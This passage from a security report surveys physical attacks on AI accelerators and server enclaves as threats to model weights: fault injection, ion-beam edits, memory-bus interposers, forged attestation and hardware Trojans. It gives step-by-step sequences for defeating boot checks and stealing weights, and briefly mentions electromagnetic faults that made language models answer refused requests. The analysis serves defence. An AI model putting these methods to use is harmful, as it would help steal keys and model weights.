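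Stripping destroys the chip, and mistakes in preparation can't be undone. Dust hides features, and uneven polishing can remove part of a layer, so Karadağ and colleagues say a perfect result takes several samples. Most of the work they reviewed covers nodes from 180 to 28 nm, and only four publications deal with fin-shaped transistors like the H100's. This published work is weak evidence of what states can do, because the equipment's cost limits practical use mostly to national security and supply-chain checks.

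Stripping the chip can also expose keys stored in fuses, which Anderson notes become visible under a suitable chemical stain. He considers this of limited interest when every device has its own key, because the attack destroys the device. That reasoning makes sense for a phone, but an accelerator's identity key is still useful after the chip is destroyed, because the thief can sign attestation statements with it elsewhere.

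Many chips store keys in antifuses, which start as insulators and become conductors when the manufacturer burns them. The security firm IOActive attacked the antifuses of Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a microcontroller costing about a dollar, in a hacking contest run by the company. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* (2025), the team used an ion beam and a failure-analysis technique that produces an image in which connected and isolated structures differ in brightness. The image showed whether at least one of two neighbouring cells held a 1, but not which one.

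How much this gives away depends on the neighbours. If they are blank, the attacker reads the key directly. If both cells in each pair hold random key bits, a quarter of the pairs reveal both bits and the others leave three possibilities each. For a 256-bit key, that is about 96 unresolved pairs:

3⁹⁶ ≈ 2¹⁵² candidates

Nobody can try that many. But Raspberry Pi thinks an attacker who also edits the circuit might be able to separate the two cells, and it recommends storing each bit next to its opposite so that every pair looks the same. The revised chip it released in July 2025 still had this weakness. IOActive had not yet tried other antifuse designs or process nodes.

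### Needles and ion beams

To capture a key in use, the attacker needs a chip that still works. In microprobing, he opens the package and touches a wire with a fine needle under a microscope. He usually targets the bus, the shared wires that carry data between a processor and its memory. According to Anderson, recording a single bus line is enough to reconstruct an AES key unless the chip masks its computation. On early smartcards, attackers also used a needle to disable jump instructions, so the processor stepped through its memory from start to finish and sent the contents over the bus.

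A focused ion beam (FIB) machine can reach wires that a needle can't, either because they are only tens of nanometres wide or because they lie under other layers of metal. It fires charged atoms at the chip and cuts with a resolution below 10 nanometres, and with the right gas it can also lay down metal or insulator. An operator can cut a sensor's wire, rejoin a fuse that the manufacturer blew to close off a test circuit, or bring a buried signal up to a pad that a needle can touch.

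Anderson puts the rental price at about $100 an hour. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) found machines from $50, but warned that they take a lot of training. It expected wiring out the pump chip's data bus to be a challenge, even though the chip had only five metal layers and was made on a 250 nm process. Accelerators have fifteen or more metal layers, so an attacker would probably go in from the back, where he would reach the transistors first.

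High-bandwidth memory is a poor target for needles and ion beams. The dies in a stack cover one another, and a probe on one of the thousands of wires between the memory and the processor would pick up only a small fraction of the traffic.

The classic defence against probing is a shield of thin sensor wires in the chip's top metal layer. STMicroelectronics introduced one in 1995. When the chip powers up, it checks the shield for breaks or short circuits and overwrites its keys if it finds any. Anderson says such a shield is straightforward to get past while the power is off. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes drilling a hole narrow enough to fit between the wires, or building a detour for the shield's signal and then cutting the original path. Some manufacturers run real signals through the shield, so the attacker has to repair whatever he cuts. Shields make probing considerably harder,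 but they cover only the front of the chip. AMD's planned sensor die would cover the back.

### Forcing an error

A digital circuit works correctly only within certain limits of voltage, temperature and clock speed. If the voltage dips briefly, the transistors slow down, a result isn't ready when the clock ticks, and the chip stores a wrong value. The dip affects everything on the same supply. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil held over the chip disturbs a smaller region and needs no connection to the supply.

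A laser is even more precise. Its light frees electrons in the silicon, which makes transistors conduct when they shouldn't. This requires a wavelength that silicon absorbs, unlike the light used for reading a chip. Anderson and a colleague first reported the effect in 2002, using a photographer's flashgun mounted on a microscope. Lasers have since caused faults in 28 nm chips with a spot about a micrometre wide. The attacker doesn't have to hit one particular transistor as long as some of the resulting errors are useful. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the latest home-built systems below €1,000.

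Some errors reveal a key mathematically. Many chips compute an RSA signature in two halves, one for each of two secret primes, p and q, whose product n is public. Suppose a fault spoils only the half that belongs to q. For a message m and public exponent e, the faulty signature s then satisfies the equation sᵉ = m modulo p but not modulo q. So p divides sᵉ − m, q doesn't, and their greatest common divisor gives the secret away:

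gcd(sᵉ − m, n) = p

An attacker can calculate the private key from one bad signature. A chip can prevent this by checking each signature before releasing it. The calculation doesn't work on AMD's attestation keys, which use elliptic curves.

An attacker can also use an error to get past a security check. The best place to do so is at start-up, when the root of trust decides which firmware to run:

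1. The attacker rewrites the firmware memory on the board. He puts in his own program, signs it with his own private key, and replaces the manufacturer's public key with the matching one.
2. The chip starts. Permanent code in the root of trust loads the public key and compares its fingerprint with a stored value. They differ, so the chip should stop.
3. A fault during the comparison makes the code carry on as if they matched.
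4. Later checks use the attacker's public key, so his program passes them without further faults.
5. The program runs with the privileges of the root of trust and reads the chip's secrets, or has the chip derive keys from them.

If the fault fails, the attacker resets the chip and tries again, so an attack that fails more than 99 per cent of the time can still be practical.

### AMD's secure processor

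In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues carried out this attack on AMD's Epyc server processors. These CPUs encrypt the memory of virtual machines to stop the server's operator from reading it. A small security processor inside the CPU manages the encryption keys and signs attestation statements.

The team opened a server, attached cheap electronics that could briefly lower the security processor's supply voltage, and let the equipment run. Preparing a Zen 3 chip, the newest generation, took under four hours. Each attempt took about three seconds, and between 0.13 and 0.20 per cent of attempts succeeded, so the average wait for a success was under an hour. The device was small enough to leave inside the server's case.

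The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, all the generations with this protection at the time, and the team extracted attestation keys from each. AMD had tried to limit the damage from stolen keys by tying them to firmware versions. The chip starts from a secret for the highest possible version and hashes it repeatedly to get the secrets for lower ones:

secret for version v − 1 = hash(secret for version v)

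Nobody can reverse a hash, so firmware with a known flaw can't derive the keys of later versions. But the team was now writing its own firmware and could give it any version number. It chose the highest, received the corresponding secret, and could calculate the keys for every lower version. An update can't fix this, because the secret at the top of the chain is burned into the chip.

Buhren and colleagues concluded that attestation on all three generations was broken. An attacker can extract a key from any processor of the right type, at home, and use it to pass off a fake machine as genuine, without touching the target server. Where the host CPU decrypts a model's weights, the fake machine could get the decryption key from any service that trusted all genuine Epyc chips of these generations.

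### A chip built to resist faults

AMD's security processor did not detect the dips in its supply voltage. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 has detectors for such dips, along with a coprocessor that double-checks critical steps and inserts random delays. In August 2024, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret from a locked chip. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries, including IOActive's, and a fifth attack came from Hextree, a firm it had hired to evaluate the chip.

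Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package to expose the back of the die and fired one laser pulse just after the chip had loaded the firmware. The pulse made the chip check the signature of a different, properly signed program and then run the unsigned one. The detectors missed the pulse because they watch the supply voltage, which the laser did not disturb. Owners could not prevent the attack on chips they already had.

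Marius Muench triggered a voltage fault without setting off the detectors, making the chip skip an instruction and start unsigned code. This took several months and many dead ends. Aedan Cullen switched debugging back on by cutting the power to the one-time memory at the right moment. Hextree found that, at best, the detectors caught many voltage faults but missed enough to leave an attack feasible with some effort. Electromagnetic pulses were local enough not to set off the detectors. Hextree could also work out the random delays by measuring the chip from outside.

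*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five attacks. Raspberry Pi acknowledged that it had overestimated the effectiveness of its detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults in a row, and the cost of a laser. Its revised chip fixes the flaws behind the fault attacks with changes to the boot code and wiring. These changes required new silicon, so an AI company with a similar flaw in its accelerators would have to replace them or guard them better.

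### From small chips to accelerators

*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that most, if not all, recent physical attacks on language-model systems targeted ordinary systems-on-chip, which put a whole computer on one die, but it considers attacks on systems built from several dies just as realistic. In *FATCAT* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses on NVIDIA's small embedded boards to make language models answer requests they would normally refuse. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) studies a plug-in stick that is among the smallest dedicated accelerators.

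That paper also cites work in which faults that flip the sign of a number helped researchers recover a network's parameters. This method is too slow for a large model. At one fault per weight and a thousand successful faults per second, recovering a trillion weights would take about 32 years.

A fine manufacturing process protects less against forced errors than against cutting, because an attacker can cause an error without hitting one particular wire. Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, has chosen a phone chip made on TSMC's 4 nm process as a target for electromagnetic faults. Heat is also less of an obstacle. An attacker has to remove an accelerator's cooler to use a laser or a coil, but an attack at start-up ends before the chip begins the heavy work that would overheat it.

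Better detection may protect an accelerator. Buhren and colleagues point to an NVIDIA patent in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor each other's voltage. They find the idea promising but warn that some voltage dips might still cause errors without triggering an alarm. They reject encrypting the commands to the voltage regulator, because an attacker can replace the regulator, and moving the regulator into the chip, because that doesn't stop electromagnetic pulses. A silicon light sensor can respond to a laser used to cause faults, but the laser's spot is small and may miss the sensor.

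Repeating the check is the other common defence, as Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of their study of hardware-enforced AI rules, mention. If each fault succeeds 0.13 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the attacker makes 1,100 attempts an hour, as on the AMD chips, then the average wait grows like this:

| Faults needed in one start-up | Attempts | One chip | 100 chips at once |
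|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 770 | 42 minutes | Under a minute |
| 2 | About 590,000 | 22 days | 5 hours |
| 3 | About 460 million | 47 years | 6 months |

A state could manage what the last column requires if the key from any one of the hundred chips were enough. The faults may also not be independent. Once the attacker has found the right timing for one, the next may be much easier, and Hextree caused two in a row fairly reliably. A chip could instead count failed starts and erase its keys after a few dozen, as some of Xilinx's FPGAs can. That would hinder an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts per chip, but a run of accidental crashes could also disable an expensive accelerator.

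### Is a large chip too hard to alter?

Some people who want to build controls into AI chips argue that even a state would struggle to change a modern accelerator's logic without breaking it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes the most detailed case. It proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each accelerator. Each block would stop some essential function unless it regularly received a signed licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of them, in circuits finer than common ion beams can resolve, without damaging the logic beside them. Nobody has yet tested the design in silicon.

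The claim about resolution is the weaker part. In an online discussion, *Putting the "verifier" on the same chip as the GPU*, the original poster had heard from chip engineers that such edits might be too hard for a state. Someone replied that gallium beams can work at about 7 nanometres and helium beams at 1 to 2, that an attacker can cut in from the back of the chip, and that a single edit takes less than an hour on a machine that rents for $100 to $350 an hour. Neither side gave an example of an edited accelerator. To know where to cut, the operator would also need the kind of map that few researchers have published for such chips.

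The claim about numbers is much stronger. Suppose a skilled operator gets 99 per cent of edits right. After a thousand edits, the chance that the chip still works is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. The thousand edits would also take up to a thousand hours and cost $100,000 or more, several times the price of the chip. Petrie is mainly concerned with people trying to unlock over 10,000 chips, and for them editing looks hopeless, whatever their budget.

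A thief who wants model weights, by contrast, needs only one key from one chip. Getting it might take a handful of edits, and he can ruin dozens of chips while practising. Copying a security block makes it harder to switch off a function that the chip performs in a thousand places, but a secret has to leak only once. Petrie's main design avoids that problem by storing only a public key on the chip, but a chip that has to decrypt weights and prove its identity must also store secrets. If an induced fault defeats that chip's start-up check, the thief doesn't even need to alter the logic.

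## Devices placed between processor and memory

An attacker who can reach the wires between a chip and its memory doesn't have to touch the chip's circuits. In 2025, two groups of university researchers broke the protections of Intel and AMD server CPUs by placing small boards on these wires, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They didn't open any accelerator, but an accelerator's confidential mode relies on the CPU next to it, so a key taken from a CPU can be enough to obtain a model's weights.

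### Why the same data always look the same

A server's main memory sits on modules that plug into motherboard slots, and an attacker can fit an interposer between a module and its slot. CPUs with a TEE therefore encrypt protected data before they leave the chip. Intel has two such TEEs, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines, and AMD's counterpart to TDX is SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how this encryption works for virtual machines. Each machine gets its own temporary key, and a cipher engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts data on the way out and decrypts them on the way back.

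The cipher has three inputs:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The encryption takes the memory address as an input, so identical data at two addresses produce different ciphertext. This hides patterns such as long runs of zeros. Because no other input varies, the same data at the same address produce the same ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains.

Suppose each address holds a single bit, and the cipher happens to work out like this:

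| | Ciphertext of 0 | Ciphertext of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Address 1 | 7F | C2 |
| Address 2 | 3A | 91 |

A program stores 0 at address 1 when it starts, then writes the bits of a secret there one after another. An observer who knows the program first sees the ciphertext 7F, so he knows that 7F stands for 0 at this address. If he then sees C2, C2, 7F, C2, the secret begins 1, 1, 0, 1. He has read these bits without learning the key, and a stronger cipher wouldn't have stopped him.

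An attacker who can also alter the traffic can replay old ciphertext. Suppose address 2 holds a flag, where 0 allows debugging and 1 forbids it. The attacker records the flag's ciphertext, 3A, while the flag is 0, waits until the program has set it to 1, and puts 3A back. The CPU decrypts this to 0 and continues, because it cannot detect that the value is out of date.

Real memory encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, which can take 2¹²⁸ values, so nobody can build a complete dictionary. The attack works only where the data come from a small set that the attacker can predict, but programs that create digital signatures handle a lot of data like that.

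A freshness counter prevents both attacks. The CPU adds a number that goes up with every write:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

Writing 0 three times now gives three different ciphertexts, and an old ciphertext decrypts to nonsense. SGX used to work this way on Intel's PC processors. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel dropped this design for servers to raise the amount of memory SGX could protect from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

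Encryption also leaves memory addresses exposed. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) pointed out that addresses leave the CPU in plaintext, so an observer can infer secrets from which addresses a program uses and when. The equipment for such an attack reportedly cost around $170,000, so companies that relied on TEEs could argue that only a well-funded laboratory would try it.

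### Four attacks on server CPUs

BadRAM, from 2024, works without an interposer. Every memory module carries a small configuration chip that reports the module's size to the CPU at start-up, and the attacker changes the reported size. For example, a module with four locations can be made to report eight. The CPU then uses three-bit addresses, but the module ignores the first bit, so addresses 001 and 101 reach the same location. The CPU blocks the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, from accessing protected data at 001, but allows it to access the same data through 101.

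An attacker can use such an alias to copy ciphertext and later put it back. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) used this method to break SEV-SNP's attestation with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to the module. According to Wilke (2025), aliasing lets an attacker forge attestation reports, so an altered virtual machine can pass for an approved one. SGX and TDX resisted the attack because Intel's CPUs check for aliases at startup.

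Some versions of BadRAM don't require physical access to the machine. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) reports that manufacturers sometimes leave the configuration chip unlocked, for example so that gamers can control coloured lights on their memory. Software with administrator rights can then rewrite the chip's contents.

Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for aliases at start-up. Battering RAM, a 2025 follow-up, gets past this check with an interposer that passes addresses through correctly during start-up and creates the aliases afterwards. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, says the device costs under 50 euros. In their conference abstract, reprinted by cysecstream (2026), the researchers report bypassing attestation on fully updated AMD systems. On Intel's, they report being able to read and write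 SGX's protected memory in plaintext, and extracting the key a platform uses to prove it is genuine.

Intel fared worse partly because server SGX encrypts the memory of all protected programs with one key. If an attacker captures ciphertext from a victim's program and replays it at the same address when that address belongs to the attacker's own program, the CPU decrypts it. AMD prevents this by giving each virtual machine its own key, but separate keys don't stop an attacker from replaying a machine's own old data to it.

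WireTap, also from 2025, reads memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built an interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and used it to extract an SGX attestation key. They did this by building a dictionary, as in the example with 7F and C2. Both WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, the older of the two memory generations in today's servers.

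With TEE.fail, the WireTap team extended the method to DDR5, which runs faster and is harder to record. They targeted the calculation of signatures. For each signature, the CPU picks a secret number k and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the software prepares a table of small multiples of the point and works through k a few bits at a time, picking one table entry for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 picks. The team made a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts and used it to recognise each pick as it crossed the bus, which gave them k.

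A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. With k, the hash h of the signed message and the curve's public order n, anyone can calculate the private key d:

d = (s × k − h) / r modulo n

Researchers needed only one signature to recover the key that certifies all the other attestation keys on an Intel machine. With it, they could create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX statement they liked. Intel's service rated the machine as fully up to date.

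AMD's newest server CPUs, the Zen 5 generation, have a feature that hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory wires. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from standard encryption software running inside a protected virtual machine.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory | Broken protection | What researchers obtained | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
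| BadRAM | About $10 | Module with an altered configuration chip | SEV-SNP | Forged attestation reports | Once, to the module; sometimes software only |
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Intel: plaintext and a provisioning key; AMD: attestation bypass | Motherboard, to fit the device; privileged software |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX | An attestation key | Physical access to a server |
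| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel: a provisioning key; AMD: signing keys from a virtual machine | Physical access and control of the operating system |

The low prices refute the argument that these attacks require a well-funded laboratory, but a state could always afford $170,000. The time and conditions the attacks require matter more to a state. The attacker doesn't have to open a chip package or thin any silicon, and the server keeps working. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

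TEE.fail would still be awkward to carry out in someone else's data centre, though not on a server the attacker owns. Intel's TEEs need at least eight modules, which provide 16 DDR5 channels, and the researchers could observe only one. They had to change the operating system so that it placed the data they wanted on that channel and forced that data out of the CPU's caches. They recorded the traffic with an external logic analyser, which a technician would probably notice.

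Attackers can also extract keys without an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret at the root of attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan, a Zen 3 server CPU. Buhren and colleagues had already obtained keys from the same generation in 2021 by inducing faults. A key server that still trusts these chips is therefore vulnerable to more than interposers.

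### From a CPU's key to a model's weights

Suppose an AI company's key server releases the key to a model's weights to any machine with a genuine Intel CPU and a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. An attacker with a provisioning key from his own CPU could proceed like this:

1. He writes an attestation statement for a protected virtual machine that runs the approved software, and signs it. No such virtual machine exists.
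2. He includes a public key in the statement and keeps the private half himself.
3. The server asks for proof of a GPU as well. He passes its random number on to a real GPU in another computer and returns the signed answer.
4. The server checks both signatures and finds that they lead back to Intel and NVIDIA. It encrypts the weights' key with the attacker's public key and sends it to him.
5. He unwraps the key and decrypts his copy of the weights on an ordinary computer.

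Chuang and colleagues showed that they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without opening the GPU or stealing its identity key. The GPU's attestation is accurate, but the CPU's attestation that a protected virtual machine controls this GPU is false. The researchers demonstrated the attack with a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both of which passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. They didn't try to steal a company's weights, but a key server that makes the same checks would also accept the false attestation.

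GPU confidential computing was designed to depend on the CPU's protections. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's version requires a protected virtual machine on the CPU, which holds sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU. They conclude that breaking into the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. Thiergart and colleagues make the same criticism of Blackwell, the GPU generation that includes the B200, because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's TEE. They want the accelerator to control both itself.

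The attacker still needs a copy of the encrypted weights, which is easier to get if customers run models on their own premises. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme for such deployments from the security company OPAQUE. It keeps the weights encrypted until the customer's CPU, and its GPU where required, prove what they are. The article notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is still inside its chip or an attacker has extracted it. A customer who wanted to cheat would already have the encrypted file, the servers and as much time as they wanted.

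An attacker who can fit an interposer to the target server can read a private key directly from its memory traffic instead of forging an attestation. Chuang and colleagues did this to a blockchain network whose members share one master key inside SGX, and used a member's private key to obtain the master key. An attacker targeting an AI company could similarly steal the private key that the approved program uses to receive the key to the weights. That attack would succeed even if the company trusted only that one server.

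Reading the weights themselves off the memory bus would be much harder. A 16-byte block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, so the attacker can't list the likely values, and the machine may write each block only once. An attacker with TEE.fail's equipment would also see only one channel in sixteen. However, Unmitigated Risk's timeline of confidential computing flaws lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in ciphertext. Battering RAM's plaintext access to SGX memory would expose any weights stored there, though a large model would more likely run in a virtual machine.

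### Memory inside the accelerator's package

None of these devices can access weights held in HBM. The package has no slot for an interposer, and a device on the CPU's memory modules can't intercept HBM traffic. Gu and colleagues describe opening the package to probe its wires as difficult, with a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon. Opening the package would also be a different attack from TEE.fail, so TEE.fail's success is weak evidence about whether a state could do it.

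Smaller accelerators often lack this protection. In many embedded systems, the accelerator shares ordinary memory chips with the CPU. Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, copied every weight of three small networks from the shared memory of an NVIDIA Jetson board. The attack required only administrator rights and did not rely on a software flaw, because the weights were in plaintext.

Naskar proposes a cipher engine that decrypts weights just before they enter the accelerator. The engine calculates the next piece of its key stream while the memory is still fetching the data, so decryption adds little delay. Nobody has built the engine yet, but it is projected to run at 22 gigabytes per second and reduce memory bandwidth by 1.6 per cent. An H100 reads its HBM at up to 3,350 gigabytes per second, about 150 times as fast, so it would need far more cipher hardware.

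Encrypting HBM would be easier for weights because they don't change while a model is serving users. The chip could encrypt the contents of each address just once per loading, with a new key each time, and wouldn't need a counter for every write. It would still need counters for the model's working data, which do change.

### Listening on the links

Weights usually cross PCIe before they reach HBM, and a tap is easier to fit there. *Hermes Attack* (2020) describes how researchers used a commercial PCIe analyser to rebuild whole neural networks from the unencrypted traffic of three consumer NVIDIA GPUs. The traffic mixes commands and data in formats that NVIDIA doesn't publish, so the researchers had to learn to interpret it before they could reconstruct a victim's model. Each copy was exactly as accurate as the original when tested on 10,000 images.

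Those networks were tiny compared with today's language models, but size isn't much of an obstacle, because a tap on a plaintext link copies the weights as fast as the machine loads them. The thief's main difficulty would be storing a terabyte of data and getting it out of the building.

Encryption prevents this, and it is easier to do well on a link than in main memory. Two chips exchange messages in order and read each one once, so a single counter at each end is enough to make every ciphertext different and to detect replays. A CPU may return to any part of its memory at any time, so it has to store a separate counter for each part.

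In confidential mode, NVIDIA's recent GPUs protect the following paths:

| Path | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU, over PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU, over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Processor to HBM, inside the package | Not encrypted | Unclear |

The entry for NVLink on the H100 comes from *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which says that secure traffic between H100s must go through the host. That is less protection than Nertney's description of the chip suggested. The same paper says that Blackwell encrypts HBM as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but its list of encrypted boundaries that add time omits HBM. An owner who depends on encrypted HBM should ask NVIDIA for a precise description.

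Asad and Grunseid measured what the encryption costs on a server with eight B200s, by running the same work with confidential mode on and off. Serving a well-configured model was about 1 to 3 per cent slower. Unsuitable software settings raised that to between 30 and 40 per cent, mostly because the CPU sent the GPU many small commands, each of which took longer over the encrypted channel. Bulk data crossed the encrypted PCIe link at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of a one-terabyte model, that takes

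125 gigabytes / 10 gigabytes per second = 12.5 seconds

This hardly matters for a model that then runs for days. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower, because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted NVLink. Losing a tenth of the speed of a $1 billion cluster is like losing $100 million of hardware.

Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection works and measured only its overhead. They also left out traffic between servers. Thiergart and colleagues recommend encrypting every link, but even that wouldn't stop an attacker with a false attestation, who gets his key from the server without tapping anything.

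### What the vendors say

AMD announced no mitigation in 2025 for either attack on its memory encryption. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says Battering RAM falls outside the published threat model, the list of attackers a product is meant to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same of TEE.fail. *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel's response to that attack, confirms that the method extends to Intel's 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but maintains the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that Intel also responded to Battering RAM by pointing to TME-MK, a version of its memory encryption.

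According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model covers an adversary who monitors or manipulates PCIe traffic, rewrites a GPU's firmware or pulls the card out of the server. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a package to probe the HBM. It also inherits the assumptions of whichever CPU the GPU is paired with, so when Intel and AMD exclude interposers, NVIDIA's customers lose protection against them too.

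Vendors have good reasons for the exclusion. They designed server TEEs for data centres where the operator guards the hardware and most attacks come over the network. Hacked hypervisors and administrators who snoop through software are much more common problems than attackers who tamper with the hardware, and TEEs still help against the first two. Full protection would slow memory for every customer, including those no spy will ever target. A company that claimed to resist all physical attacks would also mislead its customers.

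Many customers buy a TEE because they don't trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues describe blockchain networks that let anyone join from anywhere with a valid attestation, so the attacker may be the person with physical access to the machine. wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) blames exaggerated promises by large and small companies for part of the confusion about TEEs. Memory encryption also suggests more protection than vendors now promise, since one of its main purposes is to keep out people who can physically reach the memory.

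For model weights, the exclusion is easiest to defend when their owner also controls the building and can guard the memory slots. It makes much less sense when another company or country has the servers. Even an owner with perfect guards can lose the weights' key if its key server trusts every genuine CPU in the world, because an attacker can take a CPU apart elsewhere.

### Repairing the encryption

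Giving each block of memory a counter creates far too many counters to keep inside the CPU. They have to go into the same external memory, where an attacker could replay an old counter together with the old data. An integrity tree prevents this. The CPU groups the counters, say eight at a time, and protects each group with a keyed checksum and a counter of its own. It then groups those counters, and so on, until a single counter remains, which it keeps on the chip. Any old value an attacker replays will conflict with something higher up the tree.

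If each counter and each block of data protected by it follow this pattern of eight to one, the counters take up

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

of the protected memory. For 512 megabytes, that is about 73 megabytes, and a large CPU cache could hold much of it. For one terabyte, it is about 143 gigabytes. The CPU would then have to fetch many counters from external memory as well, with up to about twelve levels to check for a single read. This helps explain why Intel gave up freshness when it moved SGX to servers. *TEE Anchor* says that performance was also part of the reason the PC version disappeared.

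A checksum without counters has less overhead and detects ciphertext that an attacker has altered or moved to a different address. It doesn't detect an old block that the attacker puts back with its old checksum, or stop an eavesdropper from building a dictionary that matches ciphertext to plaintext.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode updates, the usual way to correct a CPU after sale, cannot change the encryption engine in existing CPUs. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for better hardware unrealistic as of 2026, and proposes tying attestation to an organisation that vouches for the machine.

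Several blockchain projects are already introducing such checks. Some verify that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, and others accept only CPUs on a list. These checks take almost no computing time, but everyone else has to trust whoever maintains the list. For an AI company with its own data centres, a list is an obvious precaution. A key from a CPU bought on the open market would be useless, so the attacker would have to extract one from a listed machine.

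A list alone doesn't prove where a request comes from, because someone who has copied a listed CPU's key can sign statements from anywhere. The company could have its key server respond only over a private network inside the building, but a device attached to a listed server's memory would still be inside that network.

Thiergart and colleagues would go further and remove the CPU from the arrangement. The weights would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt them, after shutting the host out of its memory. They cite Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as an example. A forged statement from a CPU would then be worthless, because the key server would send the weights' key directly to a chip that had proved its own identity. The attacker would have to extract a key from the accelerator itself. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so AI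 companies have to ask for them while chips are still in design.

NVIDIA formally launched its newest platform, Vera Rubin, in January 2026. It extends confidential computing across a whole rack, including the NVLink connections. It also uses NVIDIA's own CPU, Vera, so the attacks on Intel's and AMD's keys don't carry over directly. But customers still have to trust the CPU, and its main memory still sits outside the processor, on removable modules. How well Vera resists an interposer depends on whether its memory encryption includes freshness.

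## Implants added before delivery or during repair

Guards at a data centre can stop a stranger carrying an interposer, but they will let in a server the owner ordered, so an attacker can hide an implant in equipment before it arrives, or in a spare part. An implant is hardware secretly added to a system, or a secret change to its circuits, that copies or alters data. The term often covers altered firmware too.

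### From design to repair

A change to the circuits on a die can give direct access to keys and weights, but the attacker has to make it before the foundry finishes the chip. An attacker can add a component to a circuit board with only a soldering iron and an open case, but the component can reach only signals that leave the chips. Altered firmware requires no extra hardware. The baseboard management controller is an attractive place for it because this small computer keeps running when the server is off.

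| Stage | What someone could add | Who could add it | How the owner might find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A hidden circuit, or a flaw in a block from another firm | A designer or an outside supplier | Review of the design files |
| Foundry | Swapped or extra logic gates | Foundry staff, or someone who intercepts the files | Comparing images of finished chips with the design |
| Packaging | An extra or substituted die | Staff at the packaging plant | X-rays, or cutting open samples |
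| Board assembly | An extra or substituted component, or altered firmware | Factory staff or a parts supplier | X-rays, photographs, firmware measurement |
| Shipping | The same, in one chosen customer's machine | An intelligence service that can divert parcels | Seals, and inspection on arrival |
| Installation | A device on a connector or cable, or weakened settings | A contractor or technician | A second person watching, and later inspection |
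| Repair | A doctored spare part, or altered firmware | A technician or spare-parts dealer | Inspecting each spare, and rewriting its firmware |

NVIDIA designs its accelerators and TSMC manufactures them, so NVIDIA has to send TSMC the layout files. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to such files could replace a few logic gates with others from the same library. The rest of the foundry would then manufacture the altered chip without knowing about the change. Engineers call a malicious change like this a hardware Trojan.

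Designers can try to leave no room in a chip's layout for a malicious circuit, or Trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams hardened chip layouts and three experts tried to insert Trojans into them. Even the best layouts had some weakness the attackers could use.

The packaging stage matters more for accelerators than for most chips, because the package also contains HBM from another company. Each memory stack sits on a base die that all its traffic passes through. A Trojan in the base die could read the plaintext weights, though it would have no obvious way to send them anywhere except through the processor.

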